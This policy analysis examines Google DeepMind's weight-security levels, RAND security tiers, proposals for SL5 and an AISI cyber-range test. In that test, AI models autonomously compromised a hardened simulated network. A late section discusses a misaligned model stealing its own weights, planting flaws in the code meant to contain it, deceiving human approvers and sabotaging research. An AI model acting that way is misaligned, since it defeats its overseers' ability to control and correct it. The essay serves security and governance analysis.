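None of the measures that Google gives as examples for level 2+ would by itself stop an engineer who has accepted a bribe from copying weights that the engineer's account is allowed to read. A background check would find nothing if the engineer's record was clean before the bribe. An insider risk team might notice a change in behaviour or an unusual download, perhaps in time. Google may have other controls that would prevent the copying, since its list is not complete, but the framework mentions preventing unilateral access and data exfiltration only at level 3.

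That placement is odd for a level meant to deal with insiders. A rule that nobody can access the weights alone is among the most direct defences against a single corrupt employee, and in 2024 Google had put a version of it at level 2 of its own scale. The reason may be that the restrictions missing from 2+ disrupt research the most, while insider teams and threat hunters leave researchers' daily work largely unchanged.

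RAND's advice offers reasons both for and against this compromise. It generally recommends that companies get one level working well before investing in the next, but a company in a hurry may need to start early on higher-level measures that take a long time. On that reading, 2+ is a reasonable stage on the way to SL3. RAND also warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, so better detection of intruders does not replace limits on what an authorised person can take.

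Google's levels 3 and 4 now build on 2+ instead of SL2, so both include the new insider and detection measures. Google DeepMind made no other changes to their short lists of measures.

### The influence of the EU Code of Practice

Some of the wording around level 2+ probably comes from the EU rather than RAND. The EU published the final version of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, including Gemini.

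Under the Code, a company sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. In its change log, Google gives nearly the same pair, "non-state actors and insider threats", as the reason for 2+. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code's measures against insiders include background checks, training, sandboxes and checks of training data for tampering. Google's examples include all of these except training. The Code is the most likely source of the sandboxes for untrusted inputs and the checks of training data, because neither measure appears in RAND's SL2 or SL3 or in Google's earlier versions.

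A smaller clue is a change of wording in version 3.0, which Google published two months after the Code. Google normally writes "model weights", but here it began to refer to "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a summary by a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, lists "the protection of unreleased model parameters" among the Code's security measures.

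Google's examples for 2+ only partly match the Code. They include insider risk teams and threat hunting, and Google does not cite the Code as a source for 2+. They also do not name every weight-specific measure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, includes encryption of the weights and limits on unmonitored internal access to them. RAND already expects encryption at SL2, but Google's examples do not mention limits on unmonitored access. Google therefore seems to have used the Code as one source among several.

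The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* shows that a company's framework needs only a "high-level description" of the measures for each tier of risk, which helps explain why Google's lists are so brief. But companies that sign the Code agree to tell the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, which measures they have actually put in place. European officials may therefore learn details of Google's security that the public framework leaves out, which could help them check Google's claims.

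### Google's Secure AI Framework

Google's levels add to the security it applies across the whole company. Google DeepMind says it uses the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) and Google's common security infrastructure to provide "state-of-the-art" protections. SAIF is Google's general approach to securing AI systems, from data and hardware to finished applications. It has six elements: strong security foundations, detection and response, automated defences, consistent controls across platforms, controls that can adapt to new threats, and end-to-end risk assessments.

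Of these measures, consistent controls are probably the most relevant to weights. A research team that sets up its own storage may accidentally leave a badly protected copy of the weights there. If every team uses the same storage and access systems, security staff have fewer places to watch and can correct a weakness everywhere at once. Detection and response matter for similar reasons, because large data transfers are easier to spot when all teams' activity passes through the same monitoring.

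SAIF does not determine a model's security level, however. Its six elements apply to harmless and dangerous models alike, and Google does not explain how they would change between levels 2+ and 4. Depending on how rigorously a company followed them, all six together could stop only opportunistic hackers or also attacks by a state.

Shared infrastructure also fits the lower levels better than the higher ones. To follow RAND's storage benchmarks for SL3 and SL4, Google would have to set aside part of its infrastructure for its most dangerous models. It proposed something similar in 2024, when it listed "dedicated hardware pods for training and serving high-value models" at the top of its own scale. In version 3.1, Google mentions only "additional mitigations aimed to isolate model weights", at level 4, and does not say whether that means separate hardware.

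## The levels recommended for weapons, cyber attack and manipulation

Google recommends Security Level 2+ for any model that reaches one of its three misuse critical capability levels, which concern weapons, cyber attack and manipulation. It recommended level 2 in both 2025 versions of the framework. The table shows the levels and how the definitions changed.

| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
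|---|---|---|---|
| **CBRN weapons** | Significantly helps an actor with few resources to use scientific methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. **SL2** | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. **Level 2** | Same definition. **Level 2+** |
| **Cyber attack** | *Autonomy:* drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations. **SL2** <br>*Uplift:* cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. **SL2** | A single CCL: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. **Level 2** | Same definition. **Level 2+** |
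| **Manipulation** | No CCL | Exploratory: can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale. **Level 2** | Same definition. **Level 2+** |

### From ability to expected harm

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind defined these CCLs by what a model could do for an attacker. For cyber uplift, it specified a tenfold cut in cost compared with using 2024 AI tools. It said it was unclear how far its CCLs would translate into real-world harm.

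Version 3.0 made expected harm part of the definition. Expected harm depends on how likely attacks are and how much damage each would do, so Google now has to estimate how many people would try and how many would succeed. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. Version 3.0 also changed the baseline for cyber attack from 2024 AI tools to a world without generative AI, which makes the CCL easier to reach because help that older models already gave now counts.

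The new definitions are harder for outsiders to check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists Google's cyber threshold alongside those of other companies. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated compromise of an entire corporate-scale network that follows best practice, such as full patching. An outside laboratory could build such a network and test whether a model can break in. Google's recommendation applies only once a model adds expected harm on a severe scale, which the laboratory could not test in the same way.

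Google specifies no security level for models below the CCLs. Its ordinary security still protects a model that has reached only the tracked capability level (TCL) for CBRN, but Google alone judges whether that is enough. There is no TCL for cyber attack or manipulation.

When Google raised the three recommendations to level 2+, it barely changed the reasons given with them, except to add tampering to those for weapons. Most are reasons against stronger security, so they fitted level 2 just as well. Google now needs them to justify stopping short of level 3.

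### Weapons: the thief and the user

Google DeepMind's argument for weapons runs roughly as follows:

1. Defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, so theft, tampering or a leak could be highly damaging.
2. The actors a model would help most have low to medium resources.
3. Such actors are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of OC3, RAND's class of criminal syndicates and insiders.
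4. Level 2+ is therefore enough, and level 3, which aims to stop OC3 attackers, is not needed.

Google does not state the last step, but the argument is strong. A government weapons programme already has scientists, laboratories and materials, so a model may add little. A lone extremist with some scientific training could gain far more but would have almost no chance of breaking into Google. Criminal syndicates might manage the theft, but they mostly want money, and helping someone commit mass murder would draw intense attention from police and intelligence agencies. A leading state could probably defeat level 3 as well, so the fear that a state might pass the weights to others is a better argument for level 4 than for level 3.

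The argument works only if whoever steals the weights is also the one who uses the model. A thief could instead sell copies, give them away or publish them. A syndicate might demand a ransom from Google and release the weights if Google refused to pay. An employee who believed AI should be open to everyone might publish them without wanting to hurt anyone. Google counts a leak among the dangers in its first premise, but then considers only whether the people who would use the model could steal it.

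A thief could also keep the weights and sell access. Criminals already buy access to AI models through middlemen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on attackers who use "illegal API resellers". These resellers may not hold stolen weights, but they let customers with little skill use a service they could never have set up themselves. A reseller with a stolen model would also supply the computers to run it, which a poor buyer would otherwise lack.

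States can lose control of tools they meant to keep secret. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Within three months other attackers had used one of them in the global WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. A leaked model would probably spread more slowly, because model weights are much larger than a hacking tool and need expensive hardware to run, but nobody could reverse the leak.

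Insiders pose a different problem for Google's argument, because they count as OC3 attackers however little money they have. An employee with violent intentions and some biological training would be both a low-resourced actor and an OC3 attacker. Such people must be extremely rare, and the insider measures in 2+ give some protection against them.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind argued only that low-resourced actors were unlikely to steal weights. From version 3.0 on, it extended this argument to actors with medium resources, without defining "medium". That weakened the argument, because a group with a few hundred thousand dollars, within RAND's upper budget of $1 million for an OC3 operation, could afford to bribe someone.

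Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an OC3 attacker has a 4 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from a 2+ system, and that a stolen copy has a 10 per cent chance of reaching someone who wants to build a weapon. The risk of both happening is then 0.4 per cent a year. That is small, but every extremist who found a leaked copy could use it for as long as it remained better than what they could get elsewhere. If level 3 cut the chance of theft to 1 per cent, it would remove three quarters of this risk. The decision depends on these quantities, and Google has published no estimate of any of them.

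This recommendation seems the hardest of the three to justify. Google itself believes that society would struggle to protect itself after a leak, which makes preventing one more important.

### Cyber attack: a bet on defence

For cyber attack, Google concludes that security levels above 2+ are "likely not warranted". It concedes that well-resourced states might want the model, but argues that automated defence and changes in society could limit the damage after a theft, and that stronger security would hinder innovation.

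The concession about states favours level 4, because level 2+ addresses insiders and non-state groups. Google therefore accepts that a determined state might get a copy, and the recommendation depends on the other two premises.

Google gave a fuller account in version 2.0, reasoning that people with limited expertise could already attack poorly protected organisations, and that a stolen model would let them do so at scale. A stronger model could help fairly well-resourced groups attack governments and critical infrastructure more often. But defences might improve at the same time, so Google called the net harm from theft "relatively ambiguous". It dropped that phrase in version 3.0 but kept the conclusion.

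The best argument for Google's view is that software, unlike the human body, can be patched quickly. Defenders can lawfully use the same models and have access to their own source code, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. A state with thousands of skilled hackers may also gain less from a model than a beginner would. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about advanced state-type groups, but adds that these groups may be the most capable of causing great harm and that company frameworks generally do not set thresholds for them.

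Evidence from 2026 supports part of this. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, but Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents.

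His colleague Dave Chismon was more pessimistic. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, so automated defence would struggle to keep up. By late November the NCSC was seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using familiar weaknesses, which suggests that many organisations had not fixed problems they could have.

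Google also describes adaptation "as a response to exfiltration", which assumes that someone notices the theft. If a state copied the weights undetected, nobody would have a reason to respond. Defenders might still adapt because similar models were becoming widely available, and this may well be what Google has in mind. In that case, the theft would do most of its extra harm in the months before they adapted.

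In *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, The Decoder reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI found that models whose weights anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten. Google could reasonably object to years of slower research to protect such a short lead. But defenders with early access to a model can use those months to find and fix flaws, and a theft would give attackers the same early start.

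### What are the "costs to innovation"?

Google cites the burden of security in its reasoning on both cyber attack and manipulation, but does not quantify it in any of the three versions. It does not say how much level 3 would slow its researchers, how many extra staff it would require or which projects would suffer.

SL3 would disrupt much research, including some that makes models safer. Slower development could also delay the defensive tools on which Google's cyber argument depends. But without an estimate of the slowdown, an outsider cannot weigh it against the danger of theft, because a 2 per cent slowdown and a 30 per cent slowdown would justify very different decisions.

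The extra cost may also be lower than it appears. Google recommends level 3 or 4 for models that reach its CCLs for AI research. If one Gemini model reached both a cyber CCL and a research CCL, its weights would need the higher level anyway, and Google would already have built most of the necessary systems.

Google also has a conflict of interest, because slower research mostly hurts Google, while a stolen model would mostly hurt people outside the company. Google may still have weighed these harms fairly, but that would be easier to believe if it published its estimates.

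### Manipulation: slower harm

Google recommends level 2+ for manipulation. It argues that harm would develop more slowly than in the other domains and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both are reasons against security measures with substantial costs.

This is plausible for many kinds of manipulation. The CCL concerns a model that changes people's beliefs and behaviour over a series of interactions, so a thief who had the weights would still have to get large numbers of people to talk to the model, perhaps through fake accounts or a popular app. Social media companies can remove the accounts, journalists can expose the campaign and people can change their minds again.

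Slow harm can still be irreversible if a deadline passes before anyone notices it. A campaign might influence voters for months and come to light only after the election. It might also be harder to recognise than a cyber attack, because no system stops working and each conversation may look harmless. If the thief runs the model privately, its developer has no record of those conversations, so investigators would have to reconstruct the campaign from what they could see in public.

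Google does not name the social defences it relies on or cite evidence that they work against a model this persuasive. It also does not discuss who might steal such a model, although governments that already run influence operations are obvious candidates. Google calls the whole CCL exploratory, so its 2+ recommendation is best read as provisional.

### When the attackers have AI too

Google's reasoning about weapons depends on how much a person with modest resources can do, and the cyber CCL describes models that let such a person do more. If other developers' models have similar abilities, some people trying to steal Gemini's weights may already be using those models.

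A criminal with $10,000 whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals is hard to place on RAND's scale. The criminal is still an OC2 attacker if classed by budget, which means a system now needs stronger defences to stop OC2 attackers. If ability determines the class, the criminal belongs in OC3, and Google can no longer assume that people with modest resources fall short of that level.

Google can change its security measures without renaming its levels, because it adopted RAND's goals rather than fixed lists of measures. Version 3.1 also allows it to choose the specific measures when a model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that time.

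So far, AI seems mainly to have let ordinary attackers make more attempts. The NCSC said in November that AI was increasing their speed, scale and persistence while lowering their costs. Many were using software designed for security testing, combined with cheap open models. But Martin reported that the agency also said these tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

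More attempts can raise the chance of a successful attack even if each attempt is no better than before. If each of a hundred independent attempts has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a defence that blocks one may block every similar one. AI agents that can change their approach after each failure would weaken that protection.

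### The UK test on a simulated company

The best evidence that AI can do more than repeat old attacks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which models practise complete attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a small, weakly defended network where AISI had planted a route in. Zero Energy had stronger controls and no planted route.

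The range represented a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered Windows networks, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and security software monitored each machine.

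Each model started on a computer that could reach the research network, but it had no login details for the network. Its goal was to take control of the network's Windows systems by recovering a hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it no help beyond stating this goal.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
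| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models tested their own hypotheses about the network and built or repaired tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

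AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. A model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of complete attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

RAND allows an OC2 attacker $10,000, which would pay for 59 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. An amateur's $1,000 would pay for five. For this part of an attack, money and expert labour may no longer separate the attacker classes as RAND assumed. But AISI did not test other parts of an OC3 operation, such as bribing employees and staying hidden for months. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

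Several conditions made the models' task easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A mistake in the router's settings let them fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The range had no security staff, and AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because the set worked badly in the simulation. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

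Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and a small network with no real users or cloud systems offers fewer ways in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports clearer limits in separate tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

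### What the test implies for Google

Zero Energy differed from Google's network, so its results can't be used to estimate the chance that an AI agent would steal Gemini's weights. Google's system is far larger, and much of it runs on infrastructure Google designed itself. Google also has security staff who respond at all hours, and level 2+ adds people who actively hunt for intruders. A 15-hour run might give them time to notice an attack, but the fastest run took only about a third as long. AISI's results don't show whether the models could have avoided detection.

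The target in the test was also much smaller, since a Windows password hash is 16 bytes long and a large model's weights might take up a terabyte. An intruder with administrator rights would still have to find the weights, get them in usable form and move them out without being stopped. Limits on outgoing data hardly affect the theft of a password but could make the theft of weights take years. The test therefore makes it more important that Google's examples for level 2+ include no measures to stop data from leaving. Google names such measures only at level 3 and above.

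Safeguards are another obstacle for attackers. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader help with cybersecurity. An attacker would have to get past these or find a comparable model elsewhere. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. But the AI Security Institute cautions that its estimate of this lag does not predict whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

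Google could learn much more by running such agents against a replica of the systems that hold its own weights. Its 2+ examples already include red-teaming that simulates well-resourced attackers. In a test with security staff on duty, Google could measure whether the agents reached the weights, how much they copied and how long the staff took to notice.

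## The levels recommended for AI that speeds up AI research

Google recommends its highest levels of weight security for models that do AI research. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of Google's own AI research teams. It recommends no higher than level 2+ for the misuse capabilities.

### How the definitions changed

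| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025 and April 2026) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceleration** | Can accelerate AI development, or already has, so that AI progress is substantially faster (for example, twice as fast) than in 2020–2024 | Has already accelerated AI development, so that AI progress is substantially faster than historical rates | **3** |
| **Automation** | Can fully automate the AI research pipeline at a competitive cost, compared with people who use AI tools | Can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | **4** |

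Google DeepMind offered the doubling in version 2.0 only as an example, but it gave outsiders a specific figure to debate. RAND estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At twice that pace, the halving would take four months, and a year's improvement would rise from a factor of about 2.8 to 8. Google never said how it would measure progress, so even "2x" was open to dispute. With no figure, Google could call a 50 per cent speed-up either substantial or insubstantial without contradicting anything it has published.

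The baseline is looser too. If "historical rates" come to include 2025 and 2026, each fast year raises the bar for the next.

A less noticeable edit in version 3.0 may matter more. A model now reaches the acceleration CCL only once it has sped up AI progress that much, whereas under version 2.0 it only had to be capable of doing so. Google can measure its own research pace more reliably than it can predict a model's effect from test scores, which is a fair reason for the change. But a model can now speed up research for months before it meets the definition, and during that time only the alert threshold would prompt Google to strengthen its security.

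The new automation threshold is ambiguous because "any team" could mean every team or just one. If it means every team, the threshold is close to the old one. If one team is enough, the threshold is much lower, since a model might meet it by replacing a small group that cleans training data while people do everything else. Google's reasons for level 4 fit the first reading better.

### One theft, many capabilities

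Stealing a model that is good at AI research could enable more kinds of harm than stealing one that is good at cyber attacks, because the thief could use it to build other models, including ones that are good at cyber attacks, weapons or manipulation.

A thief would run many copies of the stolen model as researchers to find better training methods, then use those methods to train a stronger model that would take over the research. Google DeepMind argues that a model at the automation level could let someone with enough computing power quickly reach capabilities "much more powerful" than the other CCLs. It says this could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence against rapidly improving, possibly superhuman AI. It gives a milder warning for the acceleration level, that theft could affect society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it, perhaps for a long time.

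For weapons, Google reasoned that the people who would gain most from a model were unlikely to be able to steal it. The condition about computing power makes the opposite true for AI research, because training stronger models takes large data centres, and the governments that have them also tend to have capable intelligence agencies. A leading state could probably defeat level 3, so Google's own account of the danger seems to call for level 4 at both thresholds.

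### How much of the value is in the weights?

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind explained why it recommends no higher than security level 3 (SL3). It expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". If so, the weights alone would be worth less to a thief, which weakens the case for very costly security. Google had already recommended SL3 in version 2.0 without this argument, so the argument did not lower the level.

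The premise is plausible because an AI research system also includes private data, software that schedules experiments on thousands of chips, tests for comparing results, and people who decide what to try next. Someone who stole only the weights would have none of these. The contents pages of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describe some parts of AI research becoming automated while humans stay involved.

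The conclusion is harder to accept, partly because the most worrying thieves may already have their own workflows. A rival laboratory, or a government working with one, could put the stolen model into its existing system. The model might fit poorly at first, but if it is good at research software, it could help improve the fit.

Workflows are also easier to steal than weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that a valuable algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte for years would not delay the theft of a few lines.

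But if Google is right that a thief needs both the weights and the workflow, keeping either one safe would defeat the thief. RAND chose to concentrate on weights in 2024 partly because they are more practical to protect, since they are large and most people who use them never need to read them directly. On that view, the importance of the workflow is no reason to guard the weights less.

If much of the value lies in the workflow, Google should also say how well developers should protect the workflow. Its framework recommends levels only for weights. RAND published a separate five-level scale for research know-how in July 2026, three months after version 3.1, so a later version of the framework could use that scale.

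The disagreement is about how much faster a capable rival could do AI research with Gemini's weights and its own tools. Google has published no estimate of this. It does not repeat the argument when discussing the automation level. This makes sense because a model that can do a whole team's work depends less on the people and processes around it.

### Why level 4 comes with a condition

For full automation of AI research, Google recommends "exceptional security" and accepts that this may have "substantial innovation costs". Elsewhere in the framework, Google treats such costs as a reason for a lower security level.

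Google also says that the whole field must adopt SL4. It makes a similar point about all its recommendations, but only this one includes the point in its own text, probably because SL4 is so demanding. A company has to rebuild parts of its data centres and give up a good deal of convenience, and if Google did this alone, a thief could steal a comparable model from a less careful rival.

Google never recommends SL5, the level meant to withstand the top-priority operations of leading states, and does not explain why. The obvious explanation is that SL5 isn't feasible, since RAND considered it out of reach in 2024. Google presents its levels as minimums for the whole field, so recommending a level nobody could reach would amount to recommending that nobody build the models it applied to.

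### The case for SL5

The argument for SL5 is that stealing a model able to automate AI research would be one of the few operations that leading states care about most, and SL4 is not designed to stop those operations.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take this view in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote the draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. They intend it primarily for a laboratory that is approaching fully automated AI research. They expect states to have strong reasons to steal such a laboratory's model, or to stop a rival from having it.

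The second motive matters even if other countries have models just as good. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, argued that two evenly matched rivals would have more reason to sabotage each other as AI research sped up. A country set back by weeks might then lose its place for good. Nobody knows how long a setback would have to be to do this, but the argument is still a reason to reject the objection that theft hardly matters once rivals have caught up.

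Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly required a security standard aimed at roughly the attackers RAND puts in OC3, including criminal groups and employees. Anthropic expected to need stronger security, enough to prevent theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration".

One objection to SL5 is that it would make research unbearably slow. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives some idea of how slow. It would keep the whole research network disconnected from the outside world. Inside that network, the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", each within a single building and with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Only tested and signed code could run in the enclaves, and nobody could write code there interactively. Staff would work in windowless, shielded rooms, and at least two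 people with the highest clearance would have to be present.

The design's one large concession to speed is that AI models could run their experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, using code that had not gone through full human review. This would let automated research continue. People who study a model's inner workings would still have to work under the strictest rules, because they need the weights.

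Training across several sites would be hindered more, because any transfer above the data limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this rule may make distributed training infeasible, and they invite evidence that encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough.

SL5 would limit the usefulness of a research model less than that of a chatbot. RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, but a company could keep its automated researcher offline and still profit from its discoveries. Google would lose this advantage if it offered the same model to the public, because it would then have to keep copies of the weights on systems that customers can reach.

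Another objection is that the recommended levels may not be achievable. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, and Thiergart and colleagues leave some large problems unsolved. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and no one has a reliable way to detect poisoned training data. According to their draft, even Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short, because some of the protection depends on the host computer's processor and the makers of commercial chips do not design against physical attack.

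These are good reasons to doubt that a company could guarantee SL5, but weaker reasons to settle on SL4, since a partly successful attempt at SL5 would still make theft slower and more expensive.

### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not reach that level by themselves. He says that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and that one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. His proposal, published by the US think tank IFP, is a two-to-three-year government programme under the White House. It would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and continuing operations such as quarterly mock attacks by US intelligence agencies.

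The most expensive part is a set of highly secure data centres, which the government would own and run with private partners. Nevo estimates they would cost tens of billions of dollars. Before that, he wants small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them. These could also house a model in an emergency, if it turned out after training to need much better protection.

Nevo's answer to the worry about innovation is that the government would pay to develop the tools and buildings for SL5, but nobody would have to work under SL5 rules until a model justified it. Google's argument about innovation is mainly about the burden of working under those rules, so it is a weak argument against preparing for them.

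Preparing would still cost tens of billions of dollars, which might improve safety more if spent elsewhere, and facilities designed now might not suit the chips or training methods of 2029. The proposal also depends on the US government, whereas Google addresses its recommendation to developers everywhere.

### How long it would take to build

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | About a year for most of the urgent basics; perhaps five years for critical measures against the most capable attackers |
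| Thiergart (2025) | SL5 needed within one to two years, with work "about three years late" |
| Nevo | A national effort of two to three years |
| Thiergart and colleagues (2026) | The option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to activate it |

These are informed guesses, and some are closer to targets than forecasts. None gives a separate figure for SL3 or SL4. RAND's urgent basics include several SL3 measures, such as an insider threat programme and interfaces that make weights hard to copy, so a well-run company might complete much of SL3 in about a year. SL4 probably takes longer. Its measures include physical limits on outgoing data, which RAND gives as an example of work that should start early.

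Much of the delay comes from work that extra money cannot speed up. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their first draft entirely about this kind of work. Chips take years to design, so a developer that wants new security features has to request them before the design is final. Secure buildings also need early planning, because shielding and sealed walls are hard to add later. Google designs its own chips and data centres, which gives it more control over the timetable than most developers have.

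An alert threshold probably gives Google months of notice. That might be enough time to finish level 3 if most of the work were already done, but not to build level 4 from scratch.

The acceleration would make this worse. If AI progress doubled in speed, six years of progress at the old rate would happen during three years of construction, and a model might go from the acceleration CCL to the automation CCL long before the buildings were ready. AI could help with some of the work, such as finding flaws in software, but it would do less to speed up pouring concrete, building chip factories and running background checks. A company that reached the automation CCL before its security was ready would have to stop, or carry on with weaker protection than Google recommends.

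Google DeepMind says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold "where appropriate", and that its security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum. But it also says it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches the threshold. Waiting is sensible for measures that engineers can switch on quickly, but Google would need to start work on level 4 years before a model reaches the threshold. It has not published a timetable for level 4 or said whether it is working towards that level.

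Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and note that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI may be one to two years from building its successor autonomously. If those forecasts are right, even the task force's schedule for SL5 is tight.

### When the thief is the model

Since version 3.0, Google has also argued that strong security at these two CCLs protects against a model copying itself elsewhere. In the same version, it widened its description of who might exploit a stolen research model from "an actor" to "an actor (or AI systems)".

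Google DeepMind concedes in a footnote that RAND's framework is "not specifically designed to address this case" and says it uses the framework because nothing more useful exists. The footnote is attached to a sentence about the AI research CCLs in general, so "this case" may cover more than self-theft.

Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data should hinder a model as much as a person. Requiring two people to approve a copy of the weights also helps, as long as the model cannot deceive them or take over their accounts.

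Vetting does not work on a model, because it has no criminal record or bank account to check. A model is also in a stronger position than RAND's insider. It runs on the machines that hold its weights, perhaps in thousands of copies, and a model that does AI research may write some of the code that is supposed to contain it. If the model planted a flaw in that code, a human reviewer would have to find it in software that the model understands better than the reviewer does.

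Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a new kind of insider. They expect defences against states to cover much of the danger, and their rule that only tested, signed code may run near the weights would also restrict a model's code. But their first draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions. Thiergart said in 2025 that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and that containment could only provide time to find something better.

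A model could also do harm without moving its weights. It might use the company's chips for work nobody approved, or sabotage the research it was meant to do. Google relies on other safeguards against this, including monitoring and limits on what a model can do.

Google's levels also depend on how good a model is at AI research, but the risk that a model will steal its own weights depends more on whether it can evade oversight. Google has a threshold for that ability, the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, but recommends no security level for it. A model could cross that threshold well before it had accelerated AI research, and until it accelerated research, its weights would need only the protection that Google judged adequate.

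## Recommendation or commitment

Google recommends its security levels to the whole AI industry without promising to apply them itself. The framework gives Google several ways to keep developing a model whose weights are less protected than it recommends. Google has defended this by arguing that one company's security achieves little unless its competitors are secure too. Google's wording in 2024 was firmer, but it promised to meet a vaguer standard.

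### What Google said it would do

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" further development or deployment, or add other protocols, if a model set off an early warning before the right protections were ready. Either step was meant to ensure that no model reached a critical capability level (CCL) without appropriate security.

Google's one example of an added protocol was a more precise test. If the warning came from a crude test, a better one might show that the model was still well short of the CCL, and training could continue. If it showed that the CCL was close, a hold would be the obvious choice.

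This promise committed Google DeepMind to a definite outcome, but the company had not yet matched security levels to CCLs, so nobody outside it could say what "appropriate" security was. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named a level for each CCL but weakened the promise. It now said its response plan "may involve" a hold if readily available protections might not be enough.

Google also asked readers of version 2.0 to treat measures that depend on wide adoption as "recommendations for the industry collectively". It said its own use of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The protocols cover testing as well as security, so on a literal reading Google could have stopped testing its models if a rival didn't test its own.

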